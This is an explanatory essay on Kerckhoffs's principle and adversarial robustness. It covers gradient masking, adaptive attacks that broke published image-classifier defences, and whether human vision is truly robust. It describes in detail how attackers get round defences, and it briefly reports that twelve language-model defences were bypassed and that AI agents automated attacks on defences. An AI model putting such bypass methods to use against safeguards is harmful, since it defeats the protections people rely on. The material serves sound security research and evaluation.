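# Kerckhoffs's principle and the robustness of human perception

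## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and what is security through obscurity?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Security through obscurity is protection that lasts only while attackers do not know how the system works. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have adopted Kerckhoffs's principle, and they accept a defence only if it survives an attacker who knows how it works.

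The principle raises the question of whether human vision is robust or only looks robust because nobody has been able to attack it properly. The answer bears on whether engineers should try to copy it. Programs that recognise images often fail after a change that a person barely notices, while the person still names the picture correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, called this gap between people and machines "astonishingly large", though they noted that people with limited viewing time appear vulnerable to some attacks. However, a researcher who attacks a program can read every number in it, and nobody has had that kind of access to a brain.

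### The enemy knows the system

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His article *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in January 1883, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use for years. The cipher had to be unbreakable in practice, workable by telegraph, portable and easy to use. Correspondents had to be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The system also had to work without being kept secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle.

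Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as its tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. He argued that even without traitors, any of the many officers carrying a code dictionary could lose it in battle, so an army that relied on one could entrust it only to its most senior commanders. He gave an example from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He was less confident about keys than later summaries suggest. He wrote that an army must be able to change them but would be wrong to count on doing so through a long campaign.

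Petitcolas (2023) draws a more general rule from these demands in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should rely on as few secrets as possible and make each one easy to replace.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the idea into mathematics in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ, one for each key, together with the probability pᵢ that the sender picks key i. The sender turns a message M into a cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who also has key i, reverses the transformation. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every Tᵢ and every pᵢ but not which key the sender picked.

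He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not know what system they face. He replied that the definition already covers much of that ignorance. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as part of the key and give each type a probability. He also thought it was pessimistic, and therefore safe, to assume that the enemy knows the system, and that the assumption was realistic in the long run because a designer has to expect the enemy to find the system out.

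### A secret key and a secret method

Kerckhoffs reports that Julius Caesar wrote to friends by moving every letter four places along the alphabet. In English, MEET AT NOON becomes QIIX EX RSSR. Suppose two offices always use this shift and rely on nobody finding out. This is security through obscurity, because the method is their only secret. In Shannon's terms, the system has a single key of probability one, so it provides no secrecy against an enemy who knows the method and can reverse it. Once the method leaks, the enemy can read every old message and the offices need a new cipher.

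If the offices admit that they shift letters and hide only the number of places, they have a replaceable key. When the enemy learns that the number was four, the offices can switch to seven, and the same message becomes TLLA HA UVVU. The cipher is still very bad, because there are only 25 useful shifts and anyone can try them all in a few minutes. Rearranging the alphabet arbitrarily raises the number of keys to 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, which is too many to try by hand, but this cipher fails as well. Kerckhoffs explained that the most common symbol usually stands for E, and that the other letters can then be found by calculation and guesswork. Shannon calculated that an English cryptogram of this kind has just one plausible solution once it reaches about 30 letters. Kerckhoffs's principle only sets the conditions for testing a cipher, and many ciphers with a proper key fail the test, including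 some with a huge number of possible keys.

Another advantage of keys over secret methods is that a defender can calculate the odds of someone guessing a random key, but has no comparable way to do this for an algorithm. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point in a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University.

### Why designers accept the rule

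In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computer security in general. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, they called it "open design" and argued that protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it. They added that nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching from their paper four decades later in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

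Secret algorithms also create extra work. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, observed that an organisation with a secret algorithm has to change the algorithm as well as the keys whenever it sets up a separate network, and that each extra secret makes the system more fragile. He also stressed outside review. In every case he could think of, when a cryptographic system developed in secret was disclosed, outside cryptographers found flaws in it.

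A more recent example of that pattern is TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995 and kept its encryption algorithms secret. Alich, Askeland and colleagues recount in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* (2024) that three Dutch researchers extracted some of the algorithms from a radio in 2022. One algorithm, TEA-1, compresses its 80-bit key into a 32-bit register, which cuts the number of keys an attacker must try from about 10²⁴ to about four billion. An ordinary laptop can try that many in seconds. Buyers believed they were getting the full 80 bits. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI body responsible, told the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*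 that export rules had required the weakening and that governments had strongly recommended the secrecy. In 2025, Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* relayed news that the same researchers had found a similar weakness in at least one version of the extra encryption that ETSI endorsed.

ETSI eventually published the algorithms, and researchers who examined them found more weaknesses. Alich and colleagues found that the 80-bit key register of TEA-3, a cipher for emergency services outside Europe, splits into two 40-bit parts. They considered this design unnecessarily weak but could not turn it into a practical attack.

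ETSI's position has some merit. Murgatroyd pointed out that, apart from TEA-1, the vulnerabilities the Dutch team reported were in the protocol, which had always been public. Publication had not been enough to get those flaws found. Simson Garfinkel, another commenter on the CERIAS essay, likewise argued that releasing open-source code makes it safer only if people take the time to audit it and somebody fixes what they find.

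### When obscurity is acceptable

According to Crypto Museum, ETSI has stated that obscurity is also a form of security. Many security specialists would agree with a weaker version of this. The CERIAS essay is a partial retraction by someone who had helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity". It argues that hiding a design makes an attacker do more work, and that the probing involved may expose the attacker. Flaws in ordinary software do no harm until someone finds them. The essay rejects relying on secrecy as the main protection, because that protection disappears once the secret is discovered, and a clever attacker may keep exploiting the discovery without revealing it.

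Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a similar view among people accustomed to military security, who accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance but still preferred to keep its design secret. Schneier likewise distinguished between requiring a system to remain secure if published and deciding to publish it. He saw no point in publishing missile guidance algorithms, because enemies could use them and few friendly experts could. He also admitted that the principle does not suit some systems well. Airline security depends on dozens of separate secrets, from the construction of cockpit doors to the settings of bomb detectors, and no one can reduce them to a single key. He concluded that such systems are inherently fragile, though not impossible to secure.

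Obscurity can delay attackers and make their work harder. But it gives an outsider little reason to believe that a system would resist attack once its details were known, which is what someone claims by calling the system robust.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

In machine learning, the system under attack is often an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations using millions of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called parameters, are set during training. A digital picture also consists of numbers. Each pixel in a grey picture has one brightness value, commonly from 0 to 255, and each pixel in a colour picture has three such values.

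An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err, usually made by slightly changing an ordinary image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a well-known case in which classifiers labelled stop signs as speed limit signs.

To define a "small" change, researchers set a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change they allow. The L-infinity measure is the greatest change to any single pixel value. The L2 measure is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The example here is a picture of three grey pixels, with values 100, 150 and 200, altered in three ways.

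| New pixel values | Changes | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103, 146, 200 | +3, −4, 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 104, 146, 204 | +4, −4, +4 | 4 | about 6.9 |
| 100, 150, 205 | 0, 0, +5 | 5 | 5 |

An L-infinity budget of 4 allows the top two rows but not the bottom one, while an L2 budget of 5 allows the top and bottom rows but not the middle one. The difference grows with the size of the image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1,550.

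With a budget in place, robustness becomes something that researchers can define exactly. One definition that Carlini and colleagues give is the average, over many pictures, of the worst loss that any change within the budget can produce, where the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse:

average over pictures x with true label y of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

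Here f is the classifier, x′ is the altered picture, L is the loss and D is the chosen measure of change. Another common definition is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error. Random testing estimates neither quantity well. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. Researchers usually can't compute the exact worst case for a large network, so they use the worst case their attacks find, which means a poor attack makes a fragile network look robust.

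### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and researchers judge a defence against it. The attacker may want to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Capabilities are usually limited by a perturbation budget, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, even in research with no security motive.

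The attacker's knowledge matters so much because it lets them compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel picture is +2, −1 and +0.5. Brightening the first pixel by one unit then adds about 2 to the loss, and darkening the second by one adds about 1. Under an L-infinity budget of 4, the best move is to brighten the first and third pixels by 4 and darken the second by 4, as in the middle row of the table, which raises the loss by about 8 + 4 + 2 = 14. Choosing the directions by coin toss would gain nothing on average. The estimate holds only for small changes, so attackers usually take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat.

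In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and can at most query the model or attack a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect. If the target returns numerical scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value slightly in turn and recording how the score changes. A single step of the attack then takes four queries for the three-pixel picture and 150,529 for the colour image.

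Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle by having the evaluator assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret, which the defender can replace easily and nobody can extract by querying. They note that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. An experimenter can query a person by showing pictures and recording answers, but cannot measure the strengths of the connections in that person's brain or compute a gradient from them. By these definitions, every attack on human vision so far has been a black-box attack.

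## Why must a machine-learning defence survive an attacker who knows it fully?

A defence can stop every attack its inventors try and still fail on pictures almost identical to ordinary ones. People who study how the defence works can often find those pictures, so researchers insist on testing defences against attackers who have that knowledge.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

Researchers in spam filtering and malware detection considered what an attacker knows before the question became important in image research. In 2006, spammers began putting their messages in images because filters then examined only text. Filter designers responded with software that read the text in images and with signatures of known spam images. The spammers then added random noise to the images to evade both. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona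 and colleagues, 2014) used this history to argue that designers should simulate the next attack before they release a classifier.

To simulate an attack, a designer has to assume how much the attacker knows. Biggio and colleagues listed five things an attacker might know: the training data, how the system turns an object such as an email into numbers, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the system's answers to queries. They conceded that assuming perfect knowledge of the classifier might be "too pessimistic", but this assumption shows how badly the classifier could perform. They thought it more realistic that an attacker would know the algorithm and could query the system, perhaps to train a surrogate. Designers could also study less informed attackers, but any extra protection they found would depend on information that might not stay secret.

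In their 2019 guide, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to defences against adversarial examples. They call for adaptive attacks, which researchers design after the defence is fixed, using their knowledge of it. Running well-known attacks with default settings is not enough, because the inventors of those attacks tuned them against older defences. They also found no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it. Carlini and David Wagner had used such an attacker in 2017 to show that even this attacker could defeat some defences. According to the guide, they regretted not making this purpose explicit and did not want others to cite their work to justify testing only against unaware attackers.

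The same reasoning applies to computing power. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Cryptographers do rely on attackers having limited computing power, but they choose problems that nobody has the resources to solve. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguished this kind of security from that of a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day.

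### What an attack can measure

One way to define a classifier's robustness at a picture x is as the distance to the nearest picture that it gets wrong:

r(x) = min D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y

A successful attack finds a wrong answer at some distance d from x, which proves that r(x), the distance from x to the nearest error, is at most d. A better attack may find a closer error and lower that bound. But no attack can prove a lower bound on r(x), because it may have missed a closer error, so an attack that finds no error gives no bound on r(x).

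Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, wrote that the key problem with measuring robustness by attack is that attacks give an upper bound on the change needed to fool a model, while a security guarantee requires a lower bound. Getting a lower bound requires a proof that no picture within a certain distance of the original causes an error. Carlini and colleagues preferred such proofs where researchers could get them. In 2019, however, the available methods usually worked only on networks designed for the purpose, and they certified only small changes on large photographs. Each proof also covered only a specific set of pictures.

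The same problem affects the worst-loss definition of robustness, except that there a weak attack gives a figure that is too low. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attacker:

obscurity = true worst loss within the budget − worst loss the attack finds

A good result under attack can therefore mean either few nearby errors or high obscurity.

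### A classifier with no slope

A classifier that takes a single number, x, shows how obscurity can arise. Suppose it outputs "cat" when x is below 0.1 and "dog" otherwise, and the true label at x = 0 is "cat". The nearest error is at x = 0.1, so r(0) = 0.1.

In the undefended version, the classifier computes a score of 0.1 − x and outputs "cat" while the score is above zero. The score falls steadily as x rises, so an attacker starting at x = 0 can use the gradient to find that x should increase. Five steps of 0.02 bring x to 0.1, where the output is wrong.

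The defender now replaces the score with one that is +1 below 0.1 and −1 from 0.1 upwards. The classifier gives the same answer as before to every input, but the score is now flat at x = 0, so its gradient there is zero. Each step of the attack therefore has length zero, and the attacker stays at x = 0 however many steps they take. The attack finds no error at any budget, although r(0) is still 0.1. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. With a budget of 0.2, the true worst loss is 1 but the attack finds a loss of 0, so the obscurity is 1, the largest possible value.

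This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but the nearby errors remain. An attacker who knows about the step can easily get round it by querying the classifier at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 and seeing the answer change, or by following the slope of the old score and checking the results on the new one. Even a random guess between −0.2 and 0.2 finds an error one time in four. Guessing works much less well on pictures, because the number of possibilities to search can grow exponentially with the number of pixel values. Attackers therefore depend heavily on gradients, and a defence that spoils them can look very strong.

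Goodfellow made the same point with a staircase function that has 255 small steps. The function stays close to a straight line, so a designer can insert it into a network with little effect on the answers, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow used it to criticise CLEVER, a method that tries to estimate a lower bound on robustness from gradients at random points. On a network with the staircase, CLEVER would almost certainly sample only zero gradients and rate the network as highly robust, however fragile it was. Goodfellow warned that gradients can also become zero by accident, when a computer rounds a very small number to zero.

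### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as withstanding white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking in which the defence's design spoils the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model that each paper had set. They sorted the causes into three types and found a way round each.

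| Type | What spoils the gradient | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Abrupt steps or numerical errors make it missing or wrong | Substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | Random choices make it different on each run | Average it over many random choices |
| Exploding or vanishing gradients | A very long computation makes it huge or almost zero | Rewrite the problem to avoid the long computation |

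One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, works much like the staircase. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000, and the row stays the same until the brightness crosses the next level. The inventors designed their own attack on the defence and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. With an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256, their network still classified 50% of the pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the encoding in place but computed the gradient as if every step were a gentle ramp, and accuracy fell to 0%.

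The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images so that small perturbations change its answers less. They reported 80% accuracy for this version, but the new attack cut it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had trained against a weaker attack, which left it vulnerable to this one.

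The original evaluation already contained a sign that its white-box attack was too weak. That attack reduced the accuracy of the combined defence only to 80%, while a black-box attack, using pictures designed against a different network, reduced it to 67%. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse must be missing some errors. Carlini and colleagues recommended similar checks. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and random search should not find errors that a gradient attack missed. An L-infinity budget of half the brightness range lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. But a defence that passes these checks may still be fragile.

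Another of the nine defences randomly resized each picture and added a random border. Its inventors considered an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They knew the range of possible choices but not which one would be used, so the defence failed even with a fresh secret for every picture.

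Both defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, and the attackers could not reduce the robustness that the defence papers had claimed. Uesato and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with an attack that estimates slopes from queries. The network's accuracy was 47% under the gradient attack and 51% under the query attack. The gradient attack failed and the query attack succeeded on only 0.2% of pictures. Because two quite different attacks agreed this closely, the measured accuracy is probably near the true figure, though Uesato and colleagues called the evidence far from conclusive.

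### What knowledge alone can add

An attacker's ignorance can protect a defence even when the defence has usable gradients. The winner of a competition at NIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, was a network that cleaned each picture before passing it to a classifier. It had performed strongly against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced. Uesato and colleagues rebuilt it and attacked it in two ways, both limited to changes of at most 2 brightness levels. They first designed pictures against the classifier alone, and the defended system classified 75% of them correctly. When they instead followed the gradient through the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

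They also tested a detector that flags pictures with unusual statistics. It caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. They then searched for pictures that would both fool the classifier and look statistically normal, and the detector caught none of them.

### The record since 2018

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences in 2017 came with adaptive tests, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. A common fault in the original tests was reusing an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

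One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, a network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which signals are kept, so the loss stays level for a short distance and then jumps. The inventors designed it this way to make gradients useless, and claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues found the overall slope behind the jumps by averaging the gradients from 20,000 randomly altered copies of each picture, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

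The inventors had also tried a transfer attack, in which they designed pictures to fool a separately trained copy of the network and then showed them to the original. They called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they start training from different random values. They added that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a transfer attack usually cannot disprove a claim of about 50% accuracy or less.

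In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers had shown to be ineffective. Some were easy to break. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a defence from a top security conference whose inventors had tested it with an attack that made the classifier more accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

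AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could, because each defence needs its own attack. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of agents broke 37% of the defences they tried in researchers' original code and 87% of simplified versions written for teaching.

Studies from 2026 still find large differences between informed and uninformed attackers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that view web pages as images and use JPEG compression to remove perturbations. Accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against those who did. Uesato and colleagues had broken a JPEG defence eight years earlier. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard defences that clean pictures with an image-generating model, and their accuracy fell to 0.0% under an attack designed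 for that type of defence. The attack aimed for visual similarity and did not keep to the usual L-infinity or L2 budgets, so it does not refute claims about those budgets. The paper's new defence held up much better.

Researchers have made the same mistake in other areas of machine learning. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that some methods for hiding training data had looked effective only because researchers kept testing them with fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. But *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences for AI agents and found that some, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system, still protected against adaptive attacks.

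For images, adversarial training has the best record against adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method works poorly on larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and does not protect against types of change left out of training. Certified defences come with proofs, but the proofs usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

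Researchers also need a way to compare defences without inventing a new attack each time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 guide and then uses AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings. Using this standard set makes results easy to compare and avoids some common errors, but the set cannot take account of defences invented later, so it does not replace an adaptive attack.

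### Three reasons to measure robustness

Carlini and colleagues gave three common reasons for studying robustness. The first is security, since someone may profit from getting malware past a detector. The second is to find the worst that could happen by chance. If a determined attacker cannot make a system fail, random events such as bad weather are unlikely to do so either. The third is to compare machines with people. Carlini and colleagues took the large gap in robustness as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

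They argued that all three purposes "need a sense of the maximum vulnerability" of the system, and that in each case researchers should imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as long as necessary finding the best attack. This is convincing for security and worst-case testing, because an error that the evaluators missed can still do harm later.

It is easier to object to assuming a fully informed attacker when the purpose is scientific comparison. The guide itself says that the reason for a study should shape its methods, and accepts that someone testing a spam filter may assume an attacker without direct access to the model. A scientist comparing people with networks has no enemy who might steal the parameters, and could show both the same altered pictures without using inside knowledge of either. If the networks fail and the people do not, the scientist has shown that the two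 respond differently to those pictures without needing a white-box attack.

This objection is sound for claims about particular pictures, but it does not support the broader claim that people have fewer errors close to ordinary pictures. Showing people and machines the same pictures also does not make the attack equally strong against both, because a transfer attack works better the more closely the surrogate resembles the target. The picture-cleaning defence kept 75% accuracy even though the surrogate was the classifier inside it. A brain presumably differs much more from any artificial network than two such networks do from each other.

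Suppose the best known attack fools a network with an L2 change of 2, while the best known attack on people needs a change of 40. These figures are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error, so they don't establish that people are twenty times as robust. A person's nearest error could be at 40, at 5 or even at 1, in which case the person might be less robust than the network. Researchers can check whether 2 is close to the network's true distance by following its gradients and trying other white-box attacks, but they have no such check for a person. Carlini and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because the networks faced attacks designed for them, while nobody had attacked the people with comparable knowledge.

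## What is claimed about human robustness, and what would refute it?

Researchers who call human vision robust may mean that people withstand the perturbations that fool neural networks, every perturbation below a certain size, or any attacker. Each claim needs different evidence, and results that support the narrowest claim may provide little support for the others.

### Three different claims

The narrowest claim is that perturbations designed to fool networks don't fool people. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the usual contrast, in which a network gives different answers to two pictures that look identical to a person. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, also treated being fooled by adversarial examples as a difference between networks and people.

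Experimenters can test this claim by showing people the pictures that fool networks. Every picture that people misname counts against it, and if they name thousands correctly, they will probably do well on similar ones. But some correct answers are certain in advance. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) discusses a well-known perturbation that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. It changes each pixel by less than 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. Anyone who opens the saved file sees the original panda, so naming it correctly is not evidence of robustness.

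The claim that people withstand every perturbation within a budget is much bolder than the claim that they withstand attacks on networks, because those attacks produce only a tiny fraction of the possible perturbations. Suppose each value in a 224 by 224 colour picture may change by at most 2 brightness levels. Each of the 150,528 values then has five options, so the picture has about 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions, a number with more than 105,000 digits. A single version that fools people would refute the claim, but even if people named a million versions correctly, almost all of them would remain untested. Stronger support would require a search that is good at finding the worst versions, or knowledge of vision that shows that large groups of versions can't fool people.

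The claim that people withstand any attacker makes sense only with a perturbation budget. It then means that no perturbation within that budget works, because the distance to the nearest error does not depend on who is looking for it. The attacker's knowledge affects only the chance of finding that error. The different claim that people withstand today's attackers may describe only security through obscurity, and it could stop being true as attackers learn more.

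It is easy to slide from a narrow claim about human robustness to a broader one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, suggested that engineers might base defences on whatever in human biology makes people "invulnerable" to such examples when they view the picture normally. These examples were ones that fool networks, so the evidence supported only the narrowest claim, but "invulnerable" implies a much broader one. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, observed that computer vision researchers treat human perception as the gold standard for robustness, although generally nobody had examined it with the tools and intent that security researchers bring to machines.

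### The crocodile conjecture

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) give the most precise version of the claim about small perturbations. They conjecture that no change of at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can make a person see a banana as a crocodile. They accept that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether people have adversarial examples, but consider their existence "exceedingly unlikely".

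They apply the same definition to people as to networks. Start with a picture i whose true label is l, and which the viewer f labels correctly. An attacker chooses another label t in advance and looks for a perturbation δ such that

f(i) = l, f(i + δ) = t and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget. In an easier, untargeted version of the attack, any wrong label will do. With an L-infinity budget of 0.01, Wichmann and Geirhos made ResNet-50, a standard network, label the same photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill and an African crocodile. On the scale from 0 to 255, this budget is 2.55 brightness levels, or 2 in a file that stores only whole numbers.

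The conjecture can be read in a weak or a strong way. Wichmann and Geirhos say that people would be vulnerable if a small perturbation could turn an arbitrary picture into an arbitrary class. The weak reading denies only this, so it is true if even one picture cannot be turned into one class. Bananas might never look like crocodiles, for example, even if small changes could turn many photographs of cats into dogs. But Wichmann and Geirhos also sum up the conjecture as "no adversarial examples for humans", and this strong reading rules out the cats and dogs as well.

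The strong version cannot be true of every picture. Suppose an experimenter blends a photograph of a banana into one of a crocodile in 100 equal steps. No step changes any pixel by more than 0.01, but a viewer who must choose between the two labels starts with "banana" and ends with "crocodile". If the viewer always gives the same answer to the same picture, at least one of these small perturbations must change the answer. Any visual system that can tell bananas from crocodiles has such a boundary, so a sensible claim has to exclude pictures close to it.

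### Hard images, ambiguous images and illusions

Wichmann and Geirhos leave out ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit. They reason that adversarial examples are a problem for networks because attackers can make them from arbitrary pictures, including clear ones. They also exclude images that are hard to recognise, since everyone makes mistakes on these even without any perturbation.

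They make a similar argument against counting known illusions as adversarial examples. An adversarial example for people would be an illusion of a new kind, they say, but no known illusion meets the definition. Known illusions depend on special arrangements, such as notched discs placed so that people see a triangle that isn't drawn, and can't be made from just any picture.

Guan and Valiant's results cast some doubt on the idea that illusions are always rare and special. They studied the McGurk effect, in which a listener mishears a sound because a video shows a mouth forming a different one. They sampled 200 common words from novels and found that 147 contained sounds that a pilot study had suggested were vulnerable. Twenty volunteers misheard 10.0% of those 147 words from the sound alone and 24.8% with a misleading video. The effect also occurred in whole sentences from *Little Women*,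 chosen because they seemed likely to produce it. Online participants misunderstood 32.8% of them with a misleading video and 13.4% with the original one. Guan and Valiant acknowledged that this is not strictly the human counterpart of an adversarial example, because a mouth saying one word while a voice says another is not close to any ordinary input. Their experiments therefore do not refute the crocodile conjecture, but they show that an illusion can affect a large share of everyday material once somebody looks for it systematically.

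Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gave a different reason for separating the two. Visual illusions take great skill to create, whereas an attacker can fool a network on many images with one step along the gradient. This is true, but we would expect the same if people and networks were equally fragile and attackers had gradients only for the networks. Borji also suggested that human vision has given up accuracy in only "a very tiny sliver" of the visual world in return for great robustness. Researchers can't tell how small that sliver is without knowing how often errors lie close to ordinary pictures, which is the quantity in dispute.

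### The argument from shape

Besides pointing to the absence of a successful attack, Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that tiny perturbations cannot change an object's shape or boundaries very much. In an earlier experiment, they and their colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and almost always went by the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed a texture bias of between 57.1% and 82.8%, depending on their design. In 2021, the group found that some newer networks relied more on shape, though still less than people did. Borji added that an edge-finding program draws almost the same outlines before and after a small attack.

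This argument deserves more weight than a failed attack designed for some other system, because it gives a reason why a whole class of perturbations should fail. But the experiment showed only which cue people prefer when both are clearly visible. It did not test whether a carefully designed pattern could interfere with how the brain extracts shape. Even if an edge-finding program can still detect the outline in the picture, the brain may fail to find it.

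The argument also depends on how one measures the change. Borji pointed out that removing a few important edges can alter what people see, even though the change is small by some of the usual measures. An L2 budget might let an attacker erase one short line by concentrating the whole change there, but an L-infinity budget of 0.01 would leave a dark line on a light background almost exactly as dark. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore chose the kind of budget for which their argument is strongest.

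### The test they would accept

Wichmann and Geirhos wrote that they would love to be proven wrong and described what would convince them. Viewers would have to choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after seeing the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds in the centre of their gaze, where vision is sharpest. Changes to the picture would have to stay within an L-infinity limit of 0.01. These conditions form a proper threat model and make the conjecture falsifiable, as Carlini and colleagues required of claims about machines. Wichmann and Geirhos did not say how many viewers would have to answer "crocodile", which matters because people sometimes press the wrong button.

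A picture that passes the test would be hard to find. Wichmann and Geirhos admit that the usual methods of finding adversarial examples don't work on people, whose perception is random, depends on what they have just seen, and provides no gradients. Estimating a single gradient from queries would take almost 42 hours for the colour picture, at one query a second. Even then, if the viewer pressed "banana" every time, the answers would not show which changes helped. An attacker can follow a network's score for "crocodile", which may rise slightly with each useful change, but a person usually answers with just a word or the press of a button.

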